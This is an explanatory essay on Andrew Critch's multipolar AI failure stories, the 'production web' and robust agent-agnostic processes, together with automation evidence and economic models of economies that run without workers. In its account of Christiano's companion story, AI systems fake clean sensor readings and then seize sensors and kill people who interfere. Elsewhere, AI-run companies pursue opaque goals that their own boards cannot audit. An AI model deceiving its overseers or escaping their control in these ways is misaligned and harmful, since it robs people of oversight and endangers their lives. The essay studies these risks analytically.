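# Production web stories and robust agent-agnostic processes in multipolar AI failure

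## What are the multipolar failure stories, and where did they come from?

The multipolar failure stories are six short pieces of fiction about how artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction without any one person, company or machine being the cause. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, published them on 31 March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. The central story, the production web, starts with software that helps managers run companies. Companies that hand more decisions to the software outcompete those that hand over fewer, and the most automated companies eventually form a network that can run without input from anyone outside it. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it hard to show a court or a regulator that anything is wrong. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible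 with human survival, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out until humans can no longer survive.

Critch says of all six stories that "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". Many people and machines do play a significant part in the ending, and he accepts that one could explain the extinction by listing them. But he thinks the list leaves out what connects them, which in the production web is the pressure on every company to produce more, and faster. He calls this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. A RAAP tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents (people, companies or programs that make choices) carry out its steps, and despite interference with some of them.

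### Who wrote them, and for whom

On LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, Critch lists a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, a job as an algorithmic stock trader, a research fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety) and part-time research at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. His stated research interests include races between companies and between nations to develop AI. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had written a white paper on the political economy of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), gave comments and helped shape the RAAP concept. Commenting under the post as tkgilbert, he emphasized market structure, specifically whether there are monopolies or unions and where regulation fits in.

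Critch wrote the post for people who think about existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), especially AI researchers. He worried that few people thought in technical terms about both how AI might end humanity and what happens when many agents interact. Such interactions include alliances and tragedies of the commons, where each user of a shared resource takes a little too much. Most of the work connecting the two subjects came from the humanities and social sciences, and he thought it gave too little attention to how engineers should build AI systems.

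Critch had already tried to interest alignment researchers in the problem of making AI safe for a whole society. In November 2020 he published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a survey that rated existing fields of research by how much they might help. He said about half of his motivation was a concern that alignment work usually dealt with one person and one AI system, and that progress there would not be enough to keep humanity safe. His argument was partly historical. Most AI researchers had treated making systems more capable as a stepping stone to making them safe and useful, and over the previous decade many had come to feel that the field had not looked far enough ahead. Critch thought alignment researchers were repeating this pattern by perfecting alignment between one person and one machine as a stepping stone to alignment with a whole society,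 and that they might reach the larger problem too late.

The survey also calculates how safe each operation must be when there are many of them. Suppose an operation involving AI happens a million times and must never cause a certain disaster. To be even 55% sure that all million operations are safe, one has to be about 99.99994% sure of each (0.55 raised to the power of one millionth). That is a good reason to care about tiny failure rates, but the trouble in the production web is different. It comes from companies competing with each other and would remain even if no software ever malfunctioned.

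The 2020 survey did not explain how anyone would die, so a reader could accept that society is more complicated than one user with one assistant and still not see how extinction would follow. Critch acknowledged this omission when he introduced the 2021 post, and he tried to correct it with the stories. He deliberately offered no solutions alongside them because he thought people should be able to recognize a problem before anyone has a convincing fix. He added that he believed the problems were tractable, but did not expect to persuade readers of that in the same post.

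### Two bakeries and some vocabulary

Suppose two bakery owners on the same street each buy an AI system to run their business. Each owner is their system's **principal**, the person or institution it acts for. Getting one system to do what its one principal wants is called **single-single alignment**.

"Aligned" is ambiguous, because a system can try to do what its owner wants and fail. Suppose it orders extra flour for a busy Saturday, but snow keeps the customers at home. The system still has **intent alignment**, because it was trying to do what the owner wanted. In the 2020 survey, Critch contrasts this with **impact alignment**, which requires the system to succeed.

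Suppose both owners want Sundays off. If both bakeries closed, people would buy their bread on Saturday and neither owner would lose much. If only one closes, its customers go across the street, and some of them stay there. So both open, each sells about as much bread in a week as before, and neither owner gets Sundays off. This can happen even if both AI systems follow their owners' instructions perfectly. It is a **bargaining failure**, an outcome that all parties think worse than an available agreement they did not reach.

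Critch's production web works the same way, with companies in place of bakeries and human control in place of Sundays. But the bakery version makes the problem look easier than Critch believes it is. Two neighbors can settle the matter by talking, and a good AI system might well suggest that they do. Thousands of companies in rival countries would find it harder to reach an agreement, and the plausibility of the stories depends partly on how much harder.

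A **multipolar** future has several powerful AI-enabled actors, while a **unipolar** future is dominated by one. The familiar picture of AI catastrophe is unipolar. In *What failure looks like* (2019), alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the stereotype of a powerful and malicious AI system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought that real failure would probably look different. One version was a slow decline in which machine learning gets people more and more of what they can measure. Critch's title seems to be a nod to that essay, although he does not list it among his influences.

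Having many powerful actors can sound reassuring, because rivals can hold each other in check. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, argues that multipolar scenarios tend to be safer for humanity than unipolar ones. Critch's stories don't refute this, because multipolar futures could be safer on average and still fail in a way that unipolar ones don't. The stories describe one such failure, in which the rivalry causes the harm.

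**Takeoff** is the period in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence, and people call it slow or fast depending on how long it lasts. Critch's slow takeoff stories take years, and his fast ones take months or less. He tells readers not to focus on the speed because he thinks the same kinds of process can arise at any pace.

### The six stories

Four of the stories are versions of the production web, and two describe what Critch calls a flash war. The fast version relies on decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), organizations whose rules and transactions run as software, usually on a blockchain.

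| Story | Speed | Who automates what | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production web 1a | Slow | Companies automate managers first, then engineers, and replace banks with digital currencies | People lose control of the companies; resources they need to live run out; extinction |
| Production web 1b | Slow | Companies automate engineers first, then managers | Same as 1a |
| Production web 1c | Slow | Companies automate managers first; some banks keep up by automating themselves; governments demand more reports, but lightly regulated countries pull ahead | Same as 1a |
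| Production web 1d | Fast | DAOs automate deal-making, then AI research, then mining, building and farming | Same as 1a |
| Flash war 1a | Fast | Two countries automate both the detection of attacks and the retaliation | One system malfunctions; the war kills everyone |
| Flash war 1b | Fast | Two countries automate detection and leave retaliation to people under orders | One system misinforms the people; the war kills everyone |

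The repetition in the last column is deliberate. Critch wrote story 1b as an edited copy of 1a, with additions in bold and deletions struck through, so that readers could see he had changed much of the cast but little of the plot. He then suggests that if the stories seem fairly easy to imagine, it is probably because the market forces behind them seem fairly realistic.

I'd be careful with that inference, and so should anyone reading the table as evidence.

 

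The stories' matching outcomes illustrate what Critch means by a robust process, but they don't show that real economies contain one, because an author can give any series of events the same ending. The stories do lay out a definite sequence of events, so readers can say which step they don't believe. One later reviewer, who admired the post, objected that nearly all the scenarios assume an economy in which a large share of firms always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can revolt.

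### What Critch took from others

Critch credits a lot of earlier work. The writer Scott Alexander had described an "ascended economy", a closed network of companies that runs without humans and comes to disregard human values, and had used the name Moloch for systems that everyone hates and everyone perpetuates. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had modeled AI developers racing each other to lower safety standards. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had written about "structural risk", which arises from the relationships between actors. Critch wanted to add an emphasis on how interchangeable the agents are and on the feedback that keeps such a process going.

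### The two questions that divided readers

A week after Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He had written it some months earlier, and Critch's post reminded him to share it. He called the two stories similar in many ways. In Christiano's, too, automated factories mostly build parts for other automated factories, people get richer while understanding less and less, and no country dares to stop alone. But Christiano describes the disaster in his title as an alignment failure. His AI systems have learned to make sure that nothing ever looks wrong on any sensor or report, and they eventually do this by seizing the sensors and stopping or killing the people who interfere.

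Critch's text gives reason to think that the AI systems in his stories are also misaligned. He writes that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, tuned to yield productive business practices, and that people eventually recognize those objectives as misaligned with human survival. If this means each AI system is failing its own principal, the remedy is the single-single alignment work that Critch had called insufficient. But if each system is serving its principal tolerably well and the harm comes from principals who cannot agree to slow down, better alignment alone may not prevent it.

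Readers also disagreed about whether the concept of a RAAP adds anything. The admiring reviewer considered the post one of the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, because it shows that catastrophe doesn't require an agent that takes over the world. The reviewer had assigned it to everyone they mentored on alignment. Another reader replied that the biggest problems do concern agency and that the post distracts from them. This reader compared that view to comments by Christiano and by Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher.

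Someone could agree with Critch that every AI system in the production web serves its owner well and still think "bargaining failure" was already an adequate name for what goes wrong.

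## How would AI-run companies come to form a production web, and does the order of automation matter?

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the first version of the production web (1a) begins when AI researchers publish an algorithm that can both understand language and make plans. Competing tech companies turn it into "management assistant" software, which analyzes a company's cash flow, workflows, messages and relationships between employees, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that they can let it direct their staff without them, including when two colleagues have fallen out.

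Critch doesn't say how large an advantage the more automated companies have, but it could grow as automation proceeds, because each person left in a process accounts for a larger share of its delay. Suppose a company needs ten days to agree on a contract because ten people each spend a day on it. If software takes over nine of the ten jobs and does each in a few seconds, the contract takes about one day. Automating the last job saves only one more day, but it makes the company hundreds of times faster than a rival that still has a person doing that job.

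The example assumes that customers care about speed and that the last person adds nothing they would pay for, which often isn't true. A hospital ordering anesthetics may be glad to wait a day while a pharmacist checks the order.

### How separate companies become a web

An automated company still has to wait for everyone it deals with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adapts Critch's story for a textbook and adds this step, using the example of an automated steel manufacturer that needs iron ore. Its purchasing software requests quotes from hundreds of suppliers. Most have sales teams that need hours or days to check the stock and work out a price, but a few have software that replies immediately. Within months, the manufacturer buys only from those few. Its software ends up dealing only with machines because they answer faster than people, not because anyone programmed it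 to prefer them.

In Critch's version, companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities start trading this way. A new kind of "precision manufacturing" company joins them. Once it has materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers, its robots can make almost anything. These companies form a production web because they can get what they need from each other.

One of the companies then develops an engineering version of the management assistant, which can write software and improve the original assistant. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the human workers at most of the companies in the web. These workers know the companies best, but they receive generous retirement packages and so have little reason to protest.

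Each company's goal is, loosely, to produce as much as possible in its industry, though its true objectives are opaque and came from training during the early boom in management software. In those years a company could hardly be productive without selling things to people, so training would have done little to separate the goal of producing things from the goal of serving customers. The difference would show only later, when the companies could produce things without serving customers.

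The companies also stop using banks, which are too slow for the pace of their deals. They switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer use ordinary payment records to see what the companies are doing. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".

At the end of the story, people die out as the resources they need disappear, so the companies don't need to attack anyone. This is the least detailed part of the story. Critch doesn't say, for example, which industries would use up the oxygen in the atmosphere or how long that would take.

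### The same plot with a different cast

The engineering-first version (1b) swaps the two products. The version in which banks adapt (1c) keeps the management software of 1a, but the institutions around the companies resist more.

| Step | 1a: management first | 1b: engineering first | 1c: banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First product | Software that advises managers, then does their job | Software that writes code from engineers' instructions | Same as 1a |
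| First jobs to go | Managers, sometimes chief executives | Engineers, sometimes chief technology officers | Same as 1a |
| Why other companies copy | Slower companies fall behind | Same as 1a | Same as 1a |
| Source of automated deal-making | Management software | Negotiation software that companies build with the coding assistant | Same as 1a |
| Trade | Automated companies form a network that can run without outsiders | Same as 1a | Same as 1a |
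| Second product | An engineering assistant that can improve the management software | A management assistant that decides what to build and instructs the coding software | Same as 1a |
| Money | Companies leave the banks for digital currencies | Same as 1a | Some banks automate themselves and gain the companies' business |
| Government | Auditors find too few records to learn much | Same as 1a | Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones loosen theirs or fall behind |
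| Ending | People can't stop the companies, lose the resources they need and die out | Same as 1a | Same as 1a, after governments find that a shutdown would mean civil war |

The biggest change is in the government row. In 1a, regulators fail because they don't know enough. In 1c, they ask companies to explain their spending and how their goals will benefit society, but still fail because countries compete for the companies' business. Grey and Segerie's adaptation has a third variant, in which the law requires AI systems to write out their reasoning. People can read the reasoning, but there is far too much of it, and it rests on more data than anyone can follow.

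Grey and Segerie also describe a different order of automation. In their story, companies automate one department at a time, starting with prices and purchasing and moving on to scheduling, deliveries and customer service. Managers try to supervise, but the purchasing software places hundreds of orders while they are still reviewing the first batch, so the companies automate management too. Manual workers last longest. The software hires them through gig platforms and tells them by phone which boxes to move and which route to take.

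Critch claims that the order of automation doesn't matter provided that certain changes eventually happen. He writes that managers can be automated before or after engineers "as long as they both eventually get automated", and that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the companies, as long as they eventually do. Given those conditions, the claim is close to true by definition, since a company with no managers and no engineers is the same company whichever group left first. But the conditions might be harder to meet in one order than in another. For example, if engineers were more likely than managers to raise the alarm, it would matter a great deal which group still had jobs when something began to go wrong.

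### The 2023 version

Critch returned to the story with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI (Critch and Russell, 2023). They kept the management-first plot but explained better why people would go along with it. The software's advice now also brings managers good publicity and useful contacts, so they have a personal reason to install software that will take their jobs. In the story, average quality of life improves in almost every country.

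The competition is also harsher in the 2023 version. Some companies keep human workers on principle, but they quickly fall behind because they can't match their rivals' prices. Eventually almost every company has either closed or automated completely. A reader of the 2021 post objected that real companies can survive for a long time without being efficient, and the harsher competition makes the 2023 version more vulnerable to this objection. The reader also thought that more work on the scenarios could probably deal with most such problems.

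Critch and Russell also changed the companies' goals. The software learns its goals by imitating human business leaders, and ends up with a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and social status. That is easier to picture than a machine that only maximizes production, since plenty of executives already want those things. But executives live among their customers and need the same things they do, such as drinkable water, and this shapes their decisions. Software that copied the decisions might not copy the reason for them.

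Because the software learns its goals from the managers it replaces, the order of automation matters in a way that it doesn't in the 2021 versions. If managers are automated first, the software learns from people who ran companies staffed by other people. If engineers are automated first, managers may spend years running companies whose technical work is already automated, and the software that later replaces them would learn from those years. It's hard to say whether it would learn better or worse goals.

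The ending is less definite than in the 2021 version. Critch and Russell present the companies' turn toward harm as only one possibility, and they end the story when humanity has to decide when and how to shut the companies down. At best, people shut them down and face decades of economic disruption, possibly including famine. At worst, people fight a war against the companies or die before they can organize a defense.

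After the story, Critch and Russell break it down into four steps:

1. AI spreads at a time when it is helping the people who use it.
2. Companies gradually hand control to AI systems, because this makes their own work faster and because they prefer to deal with other companies that are fully automated.
3. People can't agree on when to slow down or stop, or by how much.
4. Once the network can supply itself, the companies in it have no commercial reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

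The list names no profession, so the second step could start with managers, engineers or Grey and Segerie's purchasing departments. The order of automation is more likely to matter at the third step, because an agreement to slow down needs people who have noticed a problem and can make others listen.

### Who would be left to object?

Automating management before engineering leaves many more people who might notice the software doing something odd. The average American manager now oversees twelve people, according to Fortune (2026). In an engineering team of that size, replacing the manager with software leaves twelve people who can read code, while replacing the engineers leaves only the manager.

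It also leaves them with less authority. Each engineer sees a small part of the business and takes assignments from the system she would be complaining about. In 1a, that system also handles disputes among the staff. A manager who remains after the engineers are gone can see and cancel budgets and contracts, but he may have no way to check the software except by reading the reports it writes.

Engineers also have power because they can refuse to work, but only until software can do their jobs. In the engineering-first version, they lose this power at the very beginning, when most people still think of AI as a tool for programmers. Later automation is also likely to go faster, because software that can write code can help build the management software. In 1b, companies use it to build their negotiation software.

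A manager's authority is also weaker than it seems, because it covers only one company, and if that company slows down, its customers can go to another. To change the outcome, an objection has to spread through many companies or reach a government that can act on all of them. Engineers can probably spread an objection better than managers can, because there are more of them and they can explain to outsiders what the software does.

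The order of automation probably matters somewhat. Competition may push companies toward automation in every version of the story, but people would have a better chance of interrupting the process if managers were automated before engineers. This conclusion rests on guesses about how people behave at work, and it would be weaker in a company whose managers were once engineers.

### Which route have companies taken so far?

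Automation has begun with software engineering. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, estimated how much of each occupation's work people already do with Claude, giving full weight to automated use and half weight to assistance. Computer programmers ranked first, with 75% of their tasks covered, followed by customer service representatives. The figure for all computing and mathematical jobs was only 33%. The ranking may exaggerate programmers' lead because it measures only the use of Claude, which is especially popular with them. Coding was the top use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder.

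The most detailed evidence comes from a single software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that each engineer completed. The company reached the goal ten months later, when it was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as the work of AI. AI may not explain the whole increase, since the researchers could attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to it when they compared developers with their coworkers in the same month.

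The total number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of people reviewing them had grown by half. The company's staff did more reviews, but the company closed most of the gap with software. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

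This resembles the contract that needed ten people. Once AI had sped up the writing, human review held up the work, so the company automated much of the review as well. AI-written changes also took about 20% longer than other changes to get from their first human review to completion.

The company may not have lost anything by this. He and colleagues found that developers didn't later have to undo a larger share of changes, and AI reviewers may be good at the job. But that measure is crude and can miss security holes and code that nobody understands. If such problems were building up, the company's target would not have revealed them, because it counted only completed pull requests.

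In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 13% and 23% of the developers surveyed used AI to write review comments autonomously, and 39% to 46% did so with a person involved. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests may lead developers to adopt AI review, though adopting it didn't seem to eliminate the excess.

Results from He and colleagues also support the objection about efficiency. The company they studied paid for AI tools without limit and had a public target, so the setting was about as favorable as one could find. Adopting AI raised developers' output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance. A company that began automating everything tomorrow would still have to deal with its old systems, as would its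 rivals.

The evidence on management is weaker. Goldman (2026) reported that companies are using AI agents to coordinate tasks and prepare reports, which middle managers used to do, and that about 41% of employees say their company cut layers of management in the previous year. That looks a little like 1a, but a company can have fewer managers without using software to manage. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) reported that small businesses had nearly six workers per manager, up from just over three in 2019, well before the current AI tools existed. Axios attributed the cuts mainly to saving money, partly to pay for AI. Slack-Jorgensen (2025), in *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed*, noted that middle managers were still a growing share of the American workforce.

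Managers also still decide what to automate. At He and colleagues' company, a chief technology officer set the target. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms how likely they would be, in a hypothetical scenario, to use AI instead of hiring another junior employee. They were more willing when the work was standardized, and they wanted more human review when it was complex. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring. They said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganizing people's roles around it.

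So events have followed the engineering-first version more closely, but Critch's two professions have not stayed as separate as in the stories. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers had the largest proportional gain from AI, about 86%, apparently because some who had written little code could now write more. Engineers, meanwhile, are becoming managers of software. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the AI agents employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They built tools to monitor the agents instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came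 from agents waiting for a human.

Anthropic sells these agents and uses them more heavily than almost any other company, so it is more useful as an example of a company that automates most of its engineering and keeps its people than as an example of the average workplace. Its people are still in charge, but they are also the bottleneck. In Critch's stories, workers are the bottleneck shortly before a company replaces them.

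All of this evidence is about what happens inside companies. It doesn't show automated companies choosing to trade with each other because people are too slow, which is the step that would turn them into a production web.

It does suggest that the effect on engineers depends on seniority. At Anthropic, junior positions fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, although the company had tripled in size over the past year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the same study. For now, this leaves in place the most experienced engineers, who are the most likely to notice when software is doing something wrong. But senior engineers start as juniors, so a company that stops hiring juniors may have few people left in ten or fifteen years who can check its software, even if it never decided to do without them.

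## Could an economy keep running without people as workers or customers?

The obvious objection to the production web is that companies need customers. If software and robots do all the work, most people have no wages to spend, and the companies can't sell what they make. An essay on the website Resilience argues that capital can't accumulate at all without workers or consumers, because "nobody will buy the Teslas if there is no income from work".

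Losing people as customers would be a serious problem for a carmaker. It's less clear that it would be a problem for a company that sells steel to a maker of mining robots.

Critch's story depends on three claims, and someone can believe one while doubting the others. A group of industries must be physically able to supply each other with everything they use. Companies must have some reason to form such a group. The companies' owners must also lose their claim on what the group produces, because otherwise they could spend the proceeds and would be its customers.

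### The ascended economy

Scott Alexander described an economy like this five years before Critch did. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a company makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders want to retire, and a mother wants a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each replacement raises its profits. A fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Eventually the company makes batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials between similar companies. Such an economy could show all the usual signs of growth without benefiting anyone.

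Alexander also gave a much smaller example. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to make steel. Each accepts money or the other's product as payment, so they can keep trading whether or not anyone else wants steel or robots.

He wasn't sure that this could happen to a whole economy. The first companies have to sell to people, the next can sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve people directly or indirectly. A loop of companies that served nobody would have to form by accident, for example through gradual drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each slightly misjudges what the next one needs, the mine may end up doing something no person wants.

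The economist Robert Murphy thought even this conceded too much. In *No, Robot Overlords Will Not Take Over* (2016), he argued that prices always depend ultimately on what final customers want. Land that can grow grapes is expensive because people like wine. Likewise, an automated company many steps removed from any customer would lose money if it made things no customer wanted, even indirectly.

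Murphy also had two objections to the loop of steel and robots. The physical objection is that steel and robots can't keep turning into each other without some loss. The economic objection is that if steel always trades for robots at the same rate, he thought the return on the whole business must be zero, which would be odd when interest rates are usually positive. Simple arithmetic answers the economic objection and most of the physical one.

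### What a closed loop needs

In the 1930s, Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis, which records what each industry uses from every other industry. John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it put all its output back into production. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) combines the two to ask what a fully automated economy could do.

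An example with invented numbers shows how the method works. Suppose there are two industries, robots and steel, and nobody works in either. Making one unit of robots uses up 0.2 units of robots, because they wear out, and 0.4 units of steel. Making one unit of steel uses up 0.3 units of robots and 0.1 units of steel.

| To make | Robots used up | Steel used up |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units of robots | 20 | 40 |
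| 100 units of steel | 30 | 10 |
| Both | 50 | 50 |

Making 100 units of each product uses up only 50 of each. If the industries put all 100 back into production, they can make 200 of each in the next round, and output doubles every round. If people take 10 units of each, the remaining 90 are enough to make 180, so output grows by a factor of 1.8. It would keep growing at that rate if people took a tenth of everything each round. If they took half, output would stay the same indefinitely, and if they took more than half, it would shrink.

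A loop can grow if, at some mix of products, it makes more of everything than it uses up. When the four numbers are written as a matrix with a column for each industry, the largest eigenvalue is 0.5. The growth factor is 1 divided by that, or 2. Any loop of this kind can grow if its largest eigenvalue is below 1, and the calculation doesn't include customers.

With the same numbers, the return can also be above zero. Suppose a unit of robots sells for $4 and a unit of steel for $3. A unit of robots then costs $2 to make (0.2 × $4 plus 0.4 × $3), and a unit of steel costs $1.50 (0.3 × $4 plus 0.1 × $3). Both companies double their money every round, and the prices never have to change.

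Murphy is right that the loop needs outside inputs. Steel takes iron ore and energy, which the table leaves out. But ore comes out of the ground and energy can come from the sun, so unless people own the land, the industries can depend on both without depending on people.

Real economies have far more than two industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, runs the calculation on American data for 398 of them, replacing workers with robots and computers and setting household consumption to zero. The industries can still easily produce all the inputs they need, and output doubles in about a year. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17.1%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%, while robots and data centers together would account for only about 2%. These figures still include some costs that exist only because people work in industry today, such as lunches for miners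 and cabs for drivers, two examples from a later post in the series.

The calculation assumes that AI can do all the work that people do now. It shows that, in that case, a lack of human customers wouldn't stop the economy by leaving factories without physical supplies.

Ownership and money hardly matter to whether a loop is physically possible. The owners might be people, governments or other companies, and Alexander's two companies could barter. Taxes and dividends matter only if people spend them on goods. Like the 10 units in the example, that spending slows the loop's growth but stops it only if it takes the whole surplus.

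### Why would companies close the loop?

Companies don't usually build things just because they can. An investor who funds robots that make steel for more robots will eventually want goods to consume, such as food.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas imagines an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers have no wages to spend, so total demand is 200 items a day. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, so most of the machines sit idle.

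In Imas's next, less simplified model, output could fall by almost half if workers' share of income fell from 60% to 5%, because owners spend a smaller part of their income than workers do. Investment could make up the difference, but it would have to rise from 15% of output to more than 50%, which Imas considers unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in. He also thinks output is unlikely to shrink in practice, partly because rich people keep finding new things to want and partly because governments would step in.

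In a production web, there would be many more profitable things to invest in. A robot company that buys steel to build more robots is a customer with money to spend. Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, made this point in slides for *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), where he called it a fallacy that people are needed to provide demand.

Investors also have an ordinary reason to wait before taking anything out of a business. In the robots-and-steel example, an owner who starts with 100 units of each can take out 50 of each every round without shrinking the business. If the owner instead takes nothing for three rounds, the business grows to 800 of each, and the owner can then take out 400 of each every round. So a loop that serves nobody this year might be a good investment if it will serve somebody later.

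Competition could make owners postpone their dividends indefinitely, even if all of them want to collect eventually. An owner who starts taking out half the output stops growing, while a rival who takes nothing keeps doubling. For this reason, Binder expects companies and countries to reinvest most of what their machines produce.

Losing human customers wouldn't necessarily make companies stop automating, either. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model companies that know layoffs will hurt their sales. Using the proportions in their illustration, suppose AI can do a $100 job for $30, saving the company $70. The worker makes up $30 of the lost wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten companies share the market equally, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales.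 Because each company saves more by automating than it loses in sales from its own layoffs, all ten automate.

In their model, the cost of fitting AI into a business rises as a company automates more, so companies may stop before replacing everyone. But with these proportions and a very large number of competitors, companies automate twice as many jobs as would be best for their combined profits. This is a bargaining failure like the bakeries', except that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think an agreement wouldn't help, because every company would gain by breaking it. A monopolist would automate less, since it would bear the whole loss.

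They find that a universal basic income would help the people who lost their jobs but wouldn't change any company's decision to automate. A tax on each automated job would change those decisions if it equaled the sales that other companies lose when the job is automated ($31.50 in the example with ten companies).

These results concern companies that still sell to people, so they don't show that companies would go on to trade only with each other. But they weaken the objection about customers, because that objection depends on companies stopping when they notice the problem, and the companies in the model notice it and continue.

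The preference for fast trading partners that Critch and Russell describe could lead companies to trade only with each other, without people as workers or customers, even if no company intended this. Money matters here mainly because slow payments would delay trade.

### Who would own what it produced?

If such a loop existed and the law still worked as it does now, the companies' profits would belong to their shareholders, who could spend them on whatever they liked. In the first comment on Alexander's post, a reader called Graeme argued that even if almost everybody became economically unnecessary, a few million extremely rich people would still own the AI. Those owners would then buy the goods, which would be bad for everyone else but wouldn't mean human extinction.

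Economic models of full automation mostly keep these owners. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) points out that automation needs investment and that some of the money comes from workers' savings, which may shrink as automation proceeds. The paper defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and AI income are enough to maintain the automated system and keep expanding it. After that point the system no longer needs workers' savings, though it still has owners. Breakaway is a financial condition, separate from whether machines can physically make more machines. Automation can make breakaway easier to sustain even while reducing total output, because it moves income from workers to the people who own the machines.

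For the story to end as Critch's does, the owners have to lose out too. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists ways for machines to gain resources at people's expense. These include methods outside the law, such as force, and legal ones, since more patient owners can get ahead by saving more. In an extreme example, the baseline model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a foreign owner can use its income only to buy domestic assets and ends up with the entire capital stock. That result depends on leaving out foreign trade, but it shows how much an owner can accumulate by spending nothing on itself.

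Murphy thought property rights would prevent this, because robots can't multiply out of control if people own the raw materials. A reader commenting on *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), his blog post about the article, asked why robots couldn't earn enough to buy the raw materials. Murphy replied that robots could act for themselves only if an owner chose to set them free, and that this would not be an accident.

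A company can already buy land in its own name, so software that makes all of a company's decisions could control land without being freed from human ownership. The shareholders would still legally own the company, but anything they get from it would depend on whether the software still does what they want and whether a court could force it to.

Taxes have a similar weakness. Imas suggests a public investment fund in which everyone holds shares that pay a dividend but can't be sold, so that nobody can lose their income through bad luck or a scam. The idea is sensible and would keep people in the economy as customers, but it requires a government that can collect what companies owe, which would be hard if its auditors couldn't follow the companies' dealings. Binder adds that a government with an automated economy doesn't need its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers, so it may have less reason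 to share the proceeds with them, as often happens in countries that depend on oil revenue.

Korinek also explains the ending better than Critch does. In his model, competition for things in fixed supply, such as land, endangers people. If machines can use a field more profitably than a farmer can, their owners can outbid the farmer for it. People could lose farmland this way without any company attacking them, and cheap manufactured goods wouldn't make up for the loss. Korinek's possible remedies include guaranteeing a subsistence income and reserving some property for people.

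People who own nothing would depend on wages. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that wages could rise or fall, because workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger output. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, expects wages to approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work. He thinks people may keep some jobs, but only ones the economy doesn't need in order to grow. People could therefore be employed and still have no power to slow the economy's growth.

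### Which inputs still need people?

As of 2026, no group of industries comes close to running without workers. Binder, who expects an industrial explosion if AI learns to do all human cognitive work, says the automated factories needed for one don't exist yet and the tools to build them are in short supply. Robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, he reports, but repairing a blast furnace is harder.

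The industries a production web would need most are automated unevenly. Chip factories move wafers by machine, but technicians install and repair the equipment. Some mines have driverless trucks but still need people to maintain them. Power companies can balance a grid largely by computer, but they send out crews when a storm brings down the lines. Maintenance is hard to automate in all three industries because breakdowns vary so much and often happen in awkward places.

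Building the production web might even create jobs for a while. Binder thinks a rush to build robots and automated factories could draw more people into manufacturing until the new machines were ready. These workers would earn wages and buy things, so the customers would disappear later than the objection suggests.

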